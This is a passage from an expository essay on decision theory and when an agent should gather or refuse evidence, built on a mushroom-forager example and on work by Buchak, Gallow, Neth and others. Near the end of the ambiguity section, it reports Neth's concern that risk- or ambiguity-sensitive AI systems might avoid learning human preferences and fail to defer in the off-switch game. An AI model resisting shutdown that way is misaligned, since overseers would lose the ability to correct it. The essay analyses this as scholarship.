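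Agents may therefore buy a lot of information or none. Suppose a laboratory charges the confident forager 0.11 for each percentage point of accuracy above 50. A 53 percent test costs 0.33 and is worth nothing to her, but a perfect test costs 5.5 and is worth 6, so she buys the perfect test. If the price rises to 0.13 per point, a perfect test costs 6.5 and she buys nothing. A slightly informative test is not her best purchase at any price.

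Chade and Schlee later gave examples in which the result fails, including one where a small amount of information means a small chance of learning the truth. Suppose a fraction θ of poisonous mushrooms have a red spot that edible ones never have. Looking for the spot is worth 0.3 × θ × 20 = 6θ to the forager, so its value rises in proportion to θ, starting from θ = 0. However rare the spot is, she leaves the mushroom if she sees it, so her best responses don't all approach the same act as θ approaches zero.

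De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition that depends only on the information, not on the agent's goals. If the average movement in the agent's probabilities shrinks faster than θ, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value for everyone. Otherwise, the result fails in at least one decision problem.

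The unit of measurement also matters. Some economists measure information by the number of independent observations. Richard Kihlstrom did so in 1974 in a model of consumers unsure about a product's quality, where even a small amount of information has positive marginal value. Chade and Schlee show that in other problems value can still rise faster than the number of observations, and conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in general.

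Whitmeyer (2024), *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the agent may be able to choose which small amount of information she gets. Whitmeyer measures information by how far it moves the agent's probabilities on average, for example in bits, and assumes that she gets the most useful experiment of each size. Then the first small amount always has positive marginal value, unless one act is best whatever the state. For example, the 51 percent test and a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the 80 percent test provide about the same number of bits on average. The 51 percent test is worth nothing to the confident forager, but the chance of the better test is worth 0.0034. Whitmeyer also considers an agent who gets the least useful experiment of each size. If she has finitely many acts, the first small amount is almost always worthless. So an agent that can ask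 well-chosen questions has more reason to start learning than one that has to take whatever evidence comes along.

### When to stop looking

An agent that can keep gathering evidence has to decide after each result whether to continue. Suppose the forager can repeat the 80 percent test as often as she likes, with independent errors, and pays the same price each time. Opposite results cancel out, so all that matters is how far one kind of result is ahead of the other. At each point she should compare the value of acting now with the value of testing again and then following the best plan. With the original loss of 20, this gives:

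| Price per test | Best plan | Expected utility after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Test until either result is two ahead, then follow it | 4.76 |
| 1 | Eat once "edible" is one ahead; leave once "poisonous" is two ahead | 3.60 |
| 2 | Test once and follow the result | 2.40 |
| 4 | Eat without testing | 1.00 |

At a price of 0.5, she uses about three tests on average, and if she eats the mushroom, she accepts a 2.6 percent chance that it is poisonous. At that level of risk, even a perfect test would be worth only 0.52. If "edible" results outnumbered "poisonous" ones by three, a perfect test would be worth 0.13, so she could reject any test at this price without further calculation. If testing were free, she would never have a positive reason to stop, like the machine in Bostrom's footnote that keeps counting its 32 paperclips.

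She needs to consider the tests she might take later, as well as whether the next one is worth its price. When poisoning means a loss of 200, one 80 percent test is worth nothing, but two together are worth 2.08, because two "edible" results are enough to make her eat. If each test has a price of 0.5, she should take the first and pay for a second only if the first result is "edible". This plan costs 0.81 on average, but she would never start it if she considered only one test at a time.

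The effort of taking in evidence can also explain behavior that looks irrational. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe an agent that has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. It can read a series of signals, each more likely than not to be right, but loses a little utility each time it reads one. After enough signals, another isn't worth reading, so the agent ignores all later ones. To an observer, it seems to give too much weight to first impressions.

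The cost of information can also explain how two people offered the same evidence become more opposed. Suppose one forager starts with a probability of 0.7 that a mushroom is edible and another starts with 0.37. Both pay 0.5 to read each result from the 80 percent test, and the results are "poisonous", "edible", "edible" and "edible", in that order. The second forager stops after the first result, with a probability of 0.13, and leaves the mushroom. The first reads all four, reaches 0.97 and eats it. If the second forager had kept reading, she would have reached 0.90 and eaten it too, but she couldn't have known that when she stopped, and stopping was the right choice at that price.

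### Thinking as a source of information

Thinking can also provide information, and it takes time. What Good called a chess player's "dynamic probability" that a move will win can change as she analyzes the position. But in Savage's theory, an agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so it gains nothing by calculating.

Halpern and colleagues trace the idea of taking computation into account to Good and the economist Herbert Simon. In their model, the agent chooses an algorithm, and its utility can depend on how long the algorithm runs as well as on the answer. In one example, a person sees a number below 2⁴⁰ and must say whether it is prime or pass. The person wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. Halpern and colleagues expect many people to pass unless the number is easy to judge.

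Whether that is sensible depends on how much thinking could gain. Fewer than 4 percent of the numbers in this range are prime. If someone picked the number at random, saying "not prime" without looking at it has an expected payoff of about $925. A perfect calculation would raise this to $1,000, so it is worth at most about $75. If the number is as likely to be prime as not, guessing has an expected payoff of zero, and a perfect calculation yields $999 more than passing. A person who wants to maximize expected winnings should pass only in the second case, and only if the calculation would take too much effort.

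Information can also be valuable because it saves computation. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret worth $1,000,000, locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Someone who learns the first 20 digits learns nothing about the secret, so a standard calculation gives this information no value. But a person trying one combination per second would need up to 35,000 years to open the safe without those digits, and at most 12 days with them. The standard calculation doesn't count the time saved because it either assumes that opening the safe takes no effort or leaves that step out.

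An agent can use the same rule for thinking as for testing and stop when the expected improvement in its choice is worth less than the time. To apply the rule to thinking, it needs probabilities for results it hasn't worked out yet, so Halpern and colleagues allow states in which a composite number is prime. Estimating the value of further thought also takes time, and even conditionalization can require more computation than an agent can carry out.

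### Whether most agents will pay

The bolder claim is strongest for agents with many decisions ahead. Such an agent can learn a fact once and use it repeatedly, which is why Omohundro expected self-improving systems to invest in learning. The agent also has many facts to choose from. If it considers 100 unrelated facts, each with a 5 percent chance of being worth the resources needed to learn it, the chance that at least one is worth learning is over 99 percent. So a long-lived agent with varied problems will almost certainly find some knowledge worth acquiring, although we can't infer from this which knowledge or how much.

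A long life doesn't make information worth its cost if the agent cares much less about later decisions. The course that teaches the forager to identify every mushroom costs 50 units. If each mushroom matters 15 percent less to her than the one before, perfect identification is worth at most 6/0.15 = 40 units over her whole life, so she should skip the course no matter how many mushrooms she will find.

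Information is also worth less to an agent that has few decisions left to make. *The Superintelligent Will* gives the example of the sea squirt, which settles on a rock and then digests part of its brain. Once settled, it has little left to decide and can do without that part.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that even a superintelligent agent need not pursue things that would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things and might fail anyway. Having something is never a disadvantage if it requires no sacrifice, but that is also true of birthday candles, and we don't expect intelligent machines to collect them. He also imagines Sia, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. She would be irrational to improve her mind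 first, because that would delay the milk. Very few facts are worth learning for a goal like this, though she might still check which shop is open.

Gallow then asks what Sia would do if we knew nothing about her desires. He gives each possible world a random utility, independent of the others and symmetric around the same average. So for any two acts in a one-off decision, her desires are equally likely to favor either. If she can either study or not, we should give her only a 50% chance of studying.

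With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some acts than others. If the utilities come from the same normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds averages over all of them, so it is less likely to be extremely high. Gallow suspects that cognitive enhancement makes results less predictable, since Sia can't foresee what she will choose afterward.

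Gallow did find that random desires favor options that leave more choices for later. In his example, Sia is offered a different prize each day until she takes one. She will take the first only if she prefers it to all the later ones, which is unlikely. Gallow's assumptions therefore give some support to the claim about knowledge. Suppose Sia can take a free test before deciding whether to eat a mushroom, and her desires may depend on whether she took it. If she planned to ignore the result, she would be equally likely to prefer testing or not testing. Because she can use the result, she is more likely to prefer testing, though only slightly in a problem this small. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that the bias toward more choices and the bias toward predictable results can conflict, and that he didn't know which would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

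The assumption that utilities are independent is hard to accept. It means that knowing how much Sia wants a meal after a test doesn't help us predict how much she wants the same meal without one. A person who likes mushrooms usually likes them about equally either way, and for her a free test can't make things worse. Gallow agreed in the same discussion that his way of assigning probabilities to desires was the right target for objections, and asked critics which one he should use instead. He also doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, because he knows of no natural way to do it. We therefore can't use his results to work out how often a real agent will face enough varied decisions to make knowledge worth what the agent gives up to get it.

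## Decision theories that permit refusing free evidence

Some philosophers and economists reject Good's claim that an agent should take a test if it is free. They dispute the assumption that a rational agent must maximize expected utility in Savage's form, and under several of their alternative rules, an agent can have good reason to refuse free evidence. Refusing a test because of its price is consistent with Good's claim.

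### Extra weight for bad outcomes

If someone prefers $5 for certain to an even chance of $10, the standard theory implies that the second $5 would add less utility for her than the first. But she might value every dollar equally and still dislike leaving the matter to chance. The American philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, holds that such a person can be rational and that expected utility theory can't capture her preferences. Buchak asks whether people who systematically violate the standard theory are taking permissible means to their ends. According to Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximizing expected utility is sufficient for rational preference, so she adds to the permissible attitudes to risk without replacing the usual one.

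Her rule is *risk-weighted expected utility*. To apply it, put an act's possible outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on. Start with the worst, then add each improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the second-worst, P₃ the probability of one at least as good as the third-worst, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², possible improvements count for less, and an even chance of $10 is worth only $2.50. As Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, the weight on an outcome therefore depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better.

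Suppose the forager weights risks by r(p) = p². Eating the mushroom without a test is now worth −20 + 0.7² × 30 = −5.3, so she leaves it. Then someone offers her a free test that is right 75 percent of the time. A result of "edible" would raise her probability that the mushroom is edible to 0.875, making eating it worth −20 + 0.875² × 30, or about 2.97. She can foresee that she would eat the mushroom if the result were "edible" and leave it otherwise.

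Accepting the test therefore commits her to a gamble with three outcomes: poisoning with probability 0.075, no meal with probability 0.4 and a meal with probability 0.525. Judged beforehand, the gamble is worth

−20 + 0.925² × 20 + 0.525² × 10 ≈ −0.13

Leaving the mushroom is worth 0, so she refuses the test. She would give up to 0.13 units of utility to avoid hearing the result. An expected-utility maximizer values the same test at 2.75.

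She judges the gamble differently before and after the result because the weights shift. Poisoning is twice as bad for her as a meal is good, so she should eat only if the weight on the meal is more than twice the weight on poisoning. After "edible", the weights are about 0.77 and 0.23, a ratio of 3.3. Before the test, they are about 0.28 and 0.14, a ratio of 1.9, because there is also a 40 percent chance of no meal, which ranks between the other two outcomes. An expected-utility maximizer weights outcomes by their probabilities, and the ratio of those is seven to one both before and after the result.

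How accurate the test is matters too:

| Accuracy of test | Value to an expected-utility maximizer | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.1 | −1.04 |
| 75% | 2.75 | −0.13 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 6 | 4.9 |

The risk-avoiding forager refuses only tests that are right between about 66 and 76 percent of the time. She would never eat because of a less accurate test, so it does no harm, and a more accurate one makes the gamble worth taking.

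Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, report Buchak's explanation that evidence that could change what an agent does almost always has some chance of misleading her into an act that turns out worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen. Here that chance is 7.5 percent. The benefits of free evidence always make up for this risk for an expected-utility maximizer, but they may not for someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight.

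### Allais's lotteries and Wakker's result

Information aversion is not peculiar to Buchak's formula. Campbell-Moore and Salow illustrate this with four lotteries adapted from the French economist Maurice Allais, each with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

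Lotteries A and B give the same prize as each other for tickets 12 to 100, and so do lotteries C and D. The choice between A and B is otherwise identical to the choice between C and D. Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, outcomes that two acts share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Many people, however, prefer A to B because A is safe, and prefer D to C because neither C nor D is safe.

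A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* describes three responses to these preferences: give up expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the lotteries so that the preferences fit the theory. Buchak chooses the first. If utility equals dollars and r(p) = p², lottery A is worth 1,000 and B about 990, while C is worth 12.1 and D 20, so her theory allows both preferences.

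Suppose a person with this weighting can find out for free whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, B becomes worth about 1,653 to her and A is still worth 1,000, so she will switch to B. If it isn't, A and B pay the same. Finding out therefore gives her the same payoffs as choosing B, and since she currently prefers A, she would rather not know.

Anyone with Allais's preferences will face this problem in one of the two choices, whatever theory explains those preferences. Once they know that their ticket is among the first eleven, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. They can't then prefer A in one choice and D in the other, so one of their original preferences has to change, and in that choice they have a reason to avoid finding out.

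According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, the economist Peter Wakker proved a stronger result in 1988: no theory that permits any violation of the sure-thing principle can guarantee that free evidence is worth having. Both arguments assume that the agent is *sophisticated*, meaning that she predicts what she will prefer after learning and takes this into account when deciding whether to learn.

### An agent who cares only about the truth

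In 2010 Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might sometimes make sense for a person with a practical decision to make, but still be a failure for a person who wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow reject this distinction. They argue that if risk avoidance is rational, an agent who cares only about accuracy can also have reason to avoid evidence.

For an expected-utility maximizer, relevant free evidence always improves expected accuracy under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which only an honest report has the best expected score. Graham Oddie is credited with proving this in 1997.

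The usual scoring rules need adjusting for an agent who weights risks. Suppose she thinks an event is 65 percent likely, uses the risk function r(p) = p² and pays a fine equal to the square of her error. She does best to report 50 percent, because that guarantees a fine of 0.25. Campbell-Moore and Salow give an example of an adjusted rule, which divides the squared error by either the reported probability or its complement, whichever is larger. Under that rule, she does best to report 65 percent.

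Suppose a free observation is equally likely to move her from 65 percent to 70 or to 60. Her risk-weighted penalty is 0.455 without the observation and 0.470 with it, so she does better by her own standards if she doesn't look.

Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that every smooth risk-avoiding weighting has cases like this, under every measure of accuracy that meets a few plausible conditions. The cases arise whenever an agent starts with a probability other than 1/2 and the evidence would change it only slightly. In practical decisions, very weak evidence does no harm because it doesn't change what she does. But any relevant evidence changes her probability, so even weak evidence can lower her risk-weighted expected accuracy.

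They don't say which conclusion to draw. Their result can be a reason to think that risk avoidance is irrational, or that avoiding evidence can be a respectable way to pursue the truth.

### When learning makes probabilities vaguer

Another reason to depart from Savage comes from Keynes's urn, which holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. A person might feel that giving white a probability of exactly 1/2 claims more than she knows, so she could use a range of probabilities instead. Iskandar (2026) gives a practical version of this argument in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*. Two defensible reviews of the medical evidence may disagree, and choosing one probability would make the conclusions look more precise than the evidence allows.

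Economists call this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*. One common rule is to calculate each act's expected utility under every probability in the range and choose the act with the highest minimum. This keeps the agent from relying on an optimistic probability she can't justify.

A range can become wider when the agent learns something, which is called *dilation*. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and then turns a second coin to match it or to show the opposite face, depending on a hidden switch. Nobody knows anything about how the switch is set. If q is the probability that the coins match, the probability that the second coin shows heads is

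½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

so it is exactly 1/2 whatever q is. But once you see that the first coin landed heads, the probability that the second one shows heads is q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the first landed tails, it is 1 − q, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. Either way, looking at the first coin replaces a precise probability with complete vagueness.

This can make looking at the first coin harmful. Suppose a bettor wins 3 units if the second coin shows heads and loses 2 if it shows tails. Before looking at the first coin, she values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and takes it. After looking, the lowest expected utility in her range is −2, so she declines the bet and gets 0. Because she can foresee this, she prefers not to look and would pay up to 0.5 units to avoid looking.

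In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth writes that learning isn't always valuable to agents with imprecise probabilities, citing Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (2008) and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016). He describes the link between aversion to ambiguity and aversion to information as well known, citing Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009).

The refusal depends on the worst-case rule as well as on the imprecise probabilities. Iskandar discusses other rules, including one that permits any act that is best under at least one probability in the range. Under that rule, the bettor could still take the bet after looking, because it is the better choice if the probability of heads is above 0.4. But the rule would also permit her to decline, so she would need some further reason to expect she will take it.

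Iskandar proves that under the worst-case rule, the value of information can't be negative if the agent's available plans include ignoring what she learns. His example of what happens without such plans has the same structure as the two coins. Suppose a person can bet 1 unit at even odds that the coins match. In the worst case they never match, so she declines, for a value of 0. If her choice had to depend on the first coin, she could bet only after heads or only after tails. She would then bet half the time and, in the worst case, lose every bet, so seeing the coin would have a value of −1/2. If she may also decline whatever she sees, that value is 0.

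Iskandar adds that people deciding which research to fund meet this condition because they are always free not to act on an inconclusive study. But that freedom alone doesn't help the bettor who expects to win 0.5. She can still take the bet after she sees the first coin, but she declines because it no longer seems worth taking. To protect herself from the effect of looking, she has to be able to settle on a plan beforehand and follow it.

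Ambiguity can also make information more valuable. Suppose someone must bet 1 unit at even odds on heads or tails, and the coin's bias could be anything. Each bet is worth −1 in the worst case. If she could see how the coin landed before betting, she would be sure to win 1, so the look is worth 2 under the worst-case rule. For any single probability of heads, it is worth at most 1. Iskandar notes that this difference disappears if she can choose her bet at random, because picking heads or tails with equal probability guarantees an expected value of 0 without looking.

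Information may also have no single value for an agent with a range of probabilities. In Iskandar's analysis of a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy, perfect information was worth about £329 per patient under one standard set of assumptions. Across all the probabilities he allowed, its value ranged from £84 to £514, and which treatment was better also changed. Under the worst-case rule, perfect information was worth about £189.

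According to Neth, engineers might want AI systems that are sensitive to risk or ambiguity, either because many people are or because the evidence doesn't support precise probabilities. He warns that such systems might choose not to learn what people prefer, and so might not defer to them in the off-switch game. When a referee suggested that it might be better not to build such systems, he replied that losing this option would be a significant drawback. In the simplest version of the game, however, the person knows what she prefers and her reply determines what happens. Deferring is then at least as good as any alternative in every state, so sensitivity to risk or ambiguity gives a machine no reason to refuse. It could have a reason if the reply might mislead it or leave some of the risk in place.

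### Where Blackwell's theorem survives

An agent with access to a test can replicate any plan based on a garbled version of it, whatever probabilities she has, and even if she has none. *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (Li and Zhou 2015) shows that Blackwell's theorem therefore extends to a very wide class of ambiguity-averse agents, provided they can commit to a plan before they see a result. Boğaçhan Çelen had proved this for the worst-case rule in 2012.

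The other half of the theorem also holds. If neither test is a garbling of the other, then for each test there is a decision problem in which agents of a given type in this class do better with it. Li and Zhou prove this with the same separating surface used in the modern proof of Blackwell's theorem. They assume that the agents prefer mixtures that even out their utilities across the states, and that at least one probability distribution central to the agents' preferences gives every state a positive chance.

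The theorem fails for an extreme optimist, who considers every probability possible and judges each plan by the probability most favorable to it. A forager who reasons this way assigns a value of 10 to every plan that might lead to a meal, and she can form such a plan with any test or with none. All tests are therefore equally valuable to her, even though some are garblings of others and some are not.

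Li and Zhou assume that the ambiguity is about the state and that each test's accuracy is known. Wang (2022), in *Informativeness orders over ambiguous experiments*, considers tests whose accuracy is itself ambiguous. Suppose two hospitals use the same new virus test, whose false-positive and false-negative rates are each between 0 and 2 percent, but staff at the second hospital make each error 1.01 times as often as staff at the first. Whatever the true rates are, the first hospital's test is at least as informative, and Wang shows that everyone should therefore prefer it. More generally, one ambiguous test is better for every decision-maker exactly when it ranks above the other in Blackwell's order for every belief about the unknown accuracy.

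A third test that always has an error rate of 1 percent would not be ranked against either hospital's test, because the comparison depends on what a patient believes about the new test. If patients instead judge every test by its worst possible accuracy, they all prefer the third test. Wang also assumes that patients can commit to a plan or that their preferences won't change in a way that makes them abandon it.

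Li and Zhou report that Blackwell's theorem fails in general without commitment, and Marciano Siniscalchi showed in 2011 that a sophisticated agent who uses the worst-case rule may reject free information. Li and Zhou describe an exception that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified in 2003, in which the range of probabilities is *rectangular*. This means that the agent's original range already contains every combination of probabilities she allows for the results with probabilities she allows after each result.

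The bettor's range is not rectangular. After heads on the first coin she allows that the second coin is certain to show heads, and after tails she allows this too. But her original range doesn't include the combination of the two, in which the second coin is certain to show heads whatever the first one does. If she added this and every similar combination, her initial probability for heads on the second coin would also run from 0 to 1. She would then decline the bet even before looking, so looking would do her no harm. But she would have to give up her well-founded belief that the second coin is equally likely to show heads or tails.

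### A peek into Newcomb's box

Evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey developed, drops a different assumption. An agent calculates an act's value using the probabilities of the states conditional on that act, whether the act affects the states or is only evidence about them.

Newcomb's problem shows the difference this makes. You can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a clear box containing $1,000. A psychologist has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. Suppose her predictions are right 90 percent of the time for each choice, and treat dollars as utility. On Jeffrey's theory, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so an evidential agent takes one box. Defenders of this choice point out that people who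 take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and tells the agent that the predictions are just as accurate for people who look. Once an evidential agent sees what is in the box, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because that gets her another $1,000. Agreeing to look is therefore evidence that the box is empty. Beforehand, she expects to get only $101,000 if she looks, and she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking.

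Jeffrey and Ellery Eells explored a way for an evidential agent to avoid taking only one box. If she is about to take one box, she could treat that intention as evidence about the prediction. Her actual choice might then give her no further evidence, in which case she should change her mind and take both. Skyrms doubts that this works, and objects that even if it did, the agent would be acting on free information about her own intention. She can have reason to refuse that information, just as she refuses to look in the box.

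*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act only by what it might bring about. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so a causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks first, and looking has no value to her. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for several versions of this theory. In some versions, an act can have chancy results even when the agent knows the state. For these, the theorem holds if the evidence doesn't change how much the agent wants each outcome or the chance of each outcome given the act and the state.

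But Neth notes, citing Patrick Maher (1990) among others, that Good's theorem doesn't apply even under causal decision theory if states and acts are correlated. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous only to people with a certain gene, which also makes them more likely to take tests. The forager's probability that she can eat it safely is 0.7, but would fall to 0.5 if she learned that she had chosen to take a test. She can take a free test that is right 60 percent of the time. If she does, even a favorable result will raise her probability to only 0.6, so she will leave the mushroom. Since taking the test can't give her the gene, causal decision theory has her evaluate both options with her present probability of 0.7. Refusing the test and eating is worth 1, while taking it and leaving the mushroom is worth 0, so she refuses.

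This doesn't contradict Skyrms's proof, because the forager learns both the test result and that she chose to take the test. That extra evidence leads her to leave the mushroom. Schwarz's objection to the usual statement of Good's theorem concerns the same kind of gap between a test's result and everything the agent learns.

Thinking about a choice can also produce evidence of this sort. In another of Skyrms's examples, a predictor has put $1,000 in box A if she expected you to choose B, or $1,100 in box B if she expected you to choose A. Whenever you lean toward one box, you get evidence that the money is in the other. If you keep responding to this evidence, you may never choose, and it may be better to pick a box immediately. Skyrms concludes that applying Good's theorem to this case misuses it, because the theorem assumes that learning ends in a decision.

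### Whether aversion to evidence refutes a theory

A critic of risk-weighted expected utility can point out that the forager's refusal looks odd when we consider each result separately. After "edible", she will have an option she values at 2.97, and after "poisonous", one she values at 0. She has only 0 now, so neither result would leave her worse off by her own standards at the time. Yet she would give up something of value to avoid learning the result.

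A defender can reply that the critic evaluates the gamble in pieces, while someone who cares about risk evaluates it as a whole. After an "edible" result, the forager no longer needs to consider the 40 percent chance that she would have gone without a meal. Before the test, she must consider it, and she may reasonably decide that the whole gamble isn't worth the chance of being poisoned. The critic assumes that an option acceptable after every possible result must be acceptable beforehand, which is close to the sure-thing principle that Buchak rejects.

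Wakker's result shows that a theory can't both permit Allais's preferences and require agents to accept all free evidence, but it doesn't settle which to give up. Someone who is more confident that the preferences are reasonable can use it against Good's conclusion that free evidence is worth having, and vice versa. Still, the result makes the preferences harder to defend, because a defender must also accept that it can be rational to pay to remain ignorant.

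Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only expected-utility maximizers are rational. Pettigrew also argues that expected utility theory can capture the preferences Buchak describes, while Briggs argues that Buchak's agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak replies that neither argument succeeds. If we make the preferences fit the standard theory by describing each outcome as including the risks the agent took, the forager's refusal no longer conflicts with Good's theorem. Going without a meal after a risky plan becomes a different outcome from going without one after playing safe. Taking the test therefore changes the outcomes, so the evidence is no longer free in Good's sense.

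The coin bettor's refusal is harder to defend than the forager's. The forager will act differently depending on the result, and one of the results could mislead her. The bettor knows in advance that, whichever way the first coin lands, her probability will be equally vague, she will decline the bet, and she will value her position at 0 instead of 0.5. A defender can say that the first coin does bear on the second and that she doesn't know in which direction. That explains why she becomes unsure after looking, but it doesn't justify giving up a bet that she expected to be good over both cases together. This counts more against combining vague probabilities with the worst-case rule than against vague probabilities alone.

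Refusing to look in the box adds less to the existing dispute over evidential decision theory. People who think it rational to take one box already accept that an act can be worth choosing because of what it indicates, and they can defend refusing to look in the same way. People who take both boxes will see the refusal as the same mistake as taking one box.

### Binding oneself in advance

The forager refuses the 75 percent test because of what she would do after it. If she could commit to leaving the mushroom whatever the result, the test would be worth 0 instead of −0.13, and she would have no reason to refuse it. She might do this by asking a friend to throw the mushroom away after the test. The bettor could likewise place her bet before she looks at the first coin.

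This fits a common view, which Wheeler describes as lore in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, that in every apparent exception to the rule about free evidence, the evidence only seems free. In these cases, getting the evidence would mean losing the ability to stick to a plan. Li and Zhou similarly distinguish what information contributes to a decision from what an agent gains by committing in advance, and an agent who can't commit may have to give up one for the other.

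But an agent won't always have a friend who will throw the mushroom away. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different solution called *resolute choice*, in which an agent makes a plan and carries it out even if she would now prefer something else. Campbell-Moore and Salow acknowledge that this restores Good's conclusion, but call the vindication somewhat trivial. A resolute forager who has seen the result "edible" must leave a mushroom she now thinks is worth eating, only because she decided to earlier. An evidential agent who resolves to take one box can look inside it without lowering the value of her plan, as long as the psychologist can predict that she will keep her resolution. If the box is empty, she must still leave behind $1,000 that she can see.

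Good's agent needs no such resolution, because she still prefers her best plan after every result. Even when the risk-avoiding forager binds herself to a plan, she and an expected-utility maximizer can disagree about how much evidence is worth. With the 75 percent test, the forager can do no better than resolve to ignore the result, while a maximizer with the same mushroom and utilities would give up as much as 2.75 to see it.

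## Agents that cannot rely on their own future reasoning

Suppose someone takes the forager prisoner. She can decide whether to eat her mushroom now or see the result of the 80 percent test first, but if she sees it, her captors will tamper with her brain so that she draws the opposite conclusion. She will then be confident that the mushroom is safe after "poisonous" and doubt it after "edible", so she will eat only after "poisonous". She now values that plan at −3.4, while deciding without the test is worth 1. She should therefore refuse to look, even though she maximizes expected utility and the test is free.

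People also draw wrong conclusions without surgery, so the problem isn't limited to her case, even if we could say that she is refusing the operation instead of the evidence. Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain in advance that she will conditionalize and then choose the best act. Neth argued in 2023 that a rational agent usually shouldn't be certain of this.

### A small chance of a mistake

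Suppose that nobody touches the forager's brain, but she thinks there is a probability ε that she will reason backwards from the result. The expected utility of looking is then

(1 − ε) × 4.4 + ε × (−3.4) = 4.4 − 7.8ε

This is less than 1 only if ε is more than about 44 percent, so she should still take the test unless she is almost as likely to get it backwards as not. A weak test leaves much less room for error:

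| Accuracy of test | Value if she is sure to reason correctly | Chance of reversal above which she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 31% |
| 80% | 3.4 | 44% |
| 100% | 6 | 46% |

Reversing her conclusion at random has the same effect on what she eats as reversing the test result with a die. But if someone had scrambled the test until it was nearly useless, it would do her no harm, because she would know about the scrambling and ignore the result. A mistake in her own reasoning does harm because she will act as if she hadn't made it. She violates what Skyrms calls condition M. If the chance of reversal is 10 percent, her present probability, conditional on ending up at 0.90, is only about 0.87.

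Neth proved that any positive probability of failing to conditionalize makes some free evidence worth refusing. The proof constructs a bet that the agent accepts only if she makes this mistake. For example, someone offers the forager a bet of 1 unit at even odds that her mushroom is edible, which counts only if the 80 percent test comes back "poisonous". Her correct probability after that result is 0.37, so she should decline, but if she reverses the result, her probability will be 0.90 and she will accept. Looking at the result before she answers therefore has a value of −0.1ε, which is negative for any ε above zero. The test couldn't have helped with this bet even if she reasoned perfectly, since declining is best after either result. With the 54 percent test, she can also have reason to refuse evidence that would have helped a perfect reasoner.

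A mistake can be less drastic than a reversal. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. If she first sees it land heads, she should be 2/3 confident of heads on the second toss. A $1 bet on heads at even odds is then worth about 33 cents to her, while a bet on heads that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2. But if she overreacts and becomes more than 90 percent confident, she will take the larger bet. (Neth sets her mistaken confidence at exactly 90 percent, but the two bets tie there, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.) Without seeing the first toss, she can do no better than decline every bet. She should therefore refuse to look if her chance of overreacting is greater than 1/7.

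The general proof assumes that there are outcomes with whatever utilities the bet needs and that, given the evidence, the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is really best. The second assumption is needed because a forager who reversed the test's results only when they were wrong would do better than one who conditionalized. Neth also shows that, under this second assumption, an agent's doubts about her reasoning can never make information more valuable to her.

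A person can be right to plan on conditionalizing without being certain that she will, just as she can plan to run ten kilometers without being certain of finishing. She might have a stroke, or she might know that most people commit the gambler's fallacy and have no reason to think she is an exception. If she gave such failures zero probability and then conditionalized on everything she learned, no evidence could ever make her doubt her reasoning, even evidence that she had just taken a drug that impairs it. So a defender of Good cannot remove the worry about such failures just by answering that rational agents conditionalize.

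Neth thinks this explains some ordinary caution about information. A teacher may grade papers without looking at the names because she expects to give too much weight to a student's earlier grades. A patient may avoid a blood test because he expects to see a worrying trend in small fluctuations.

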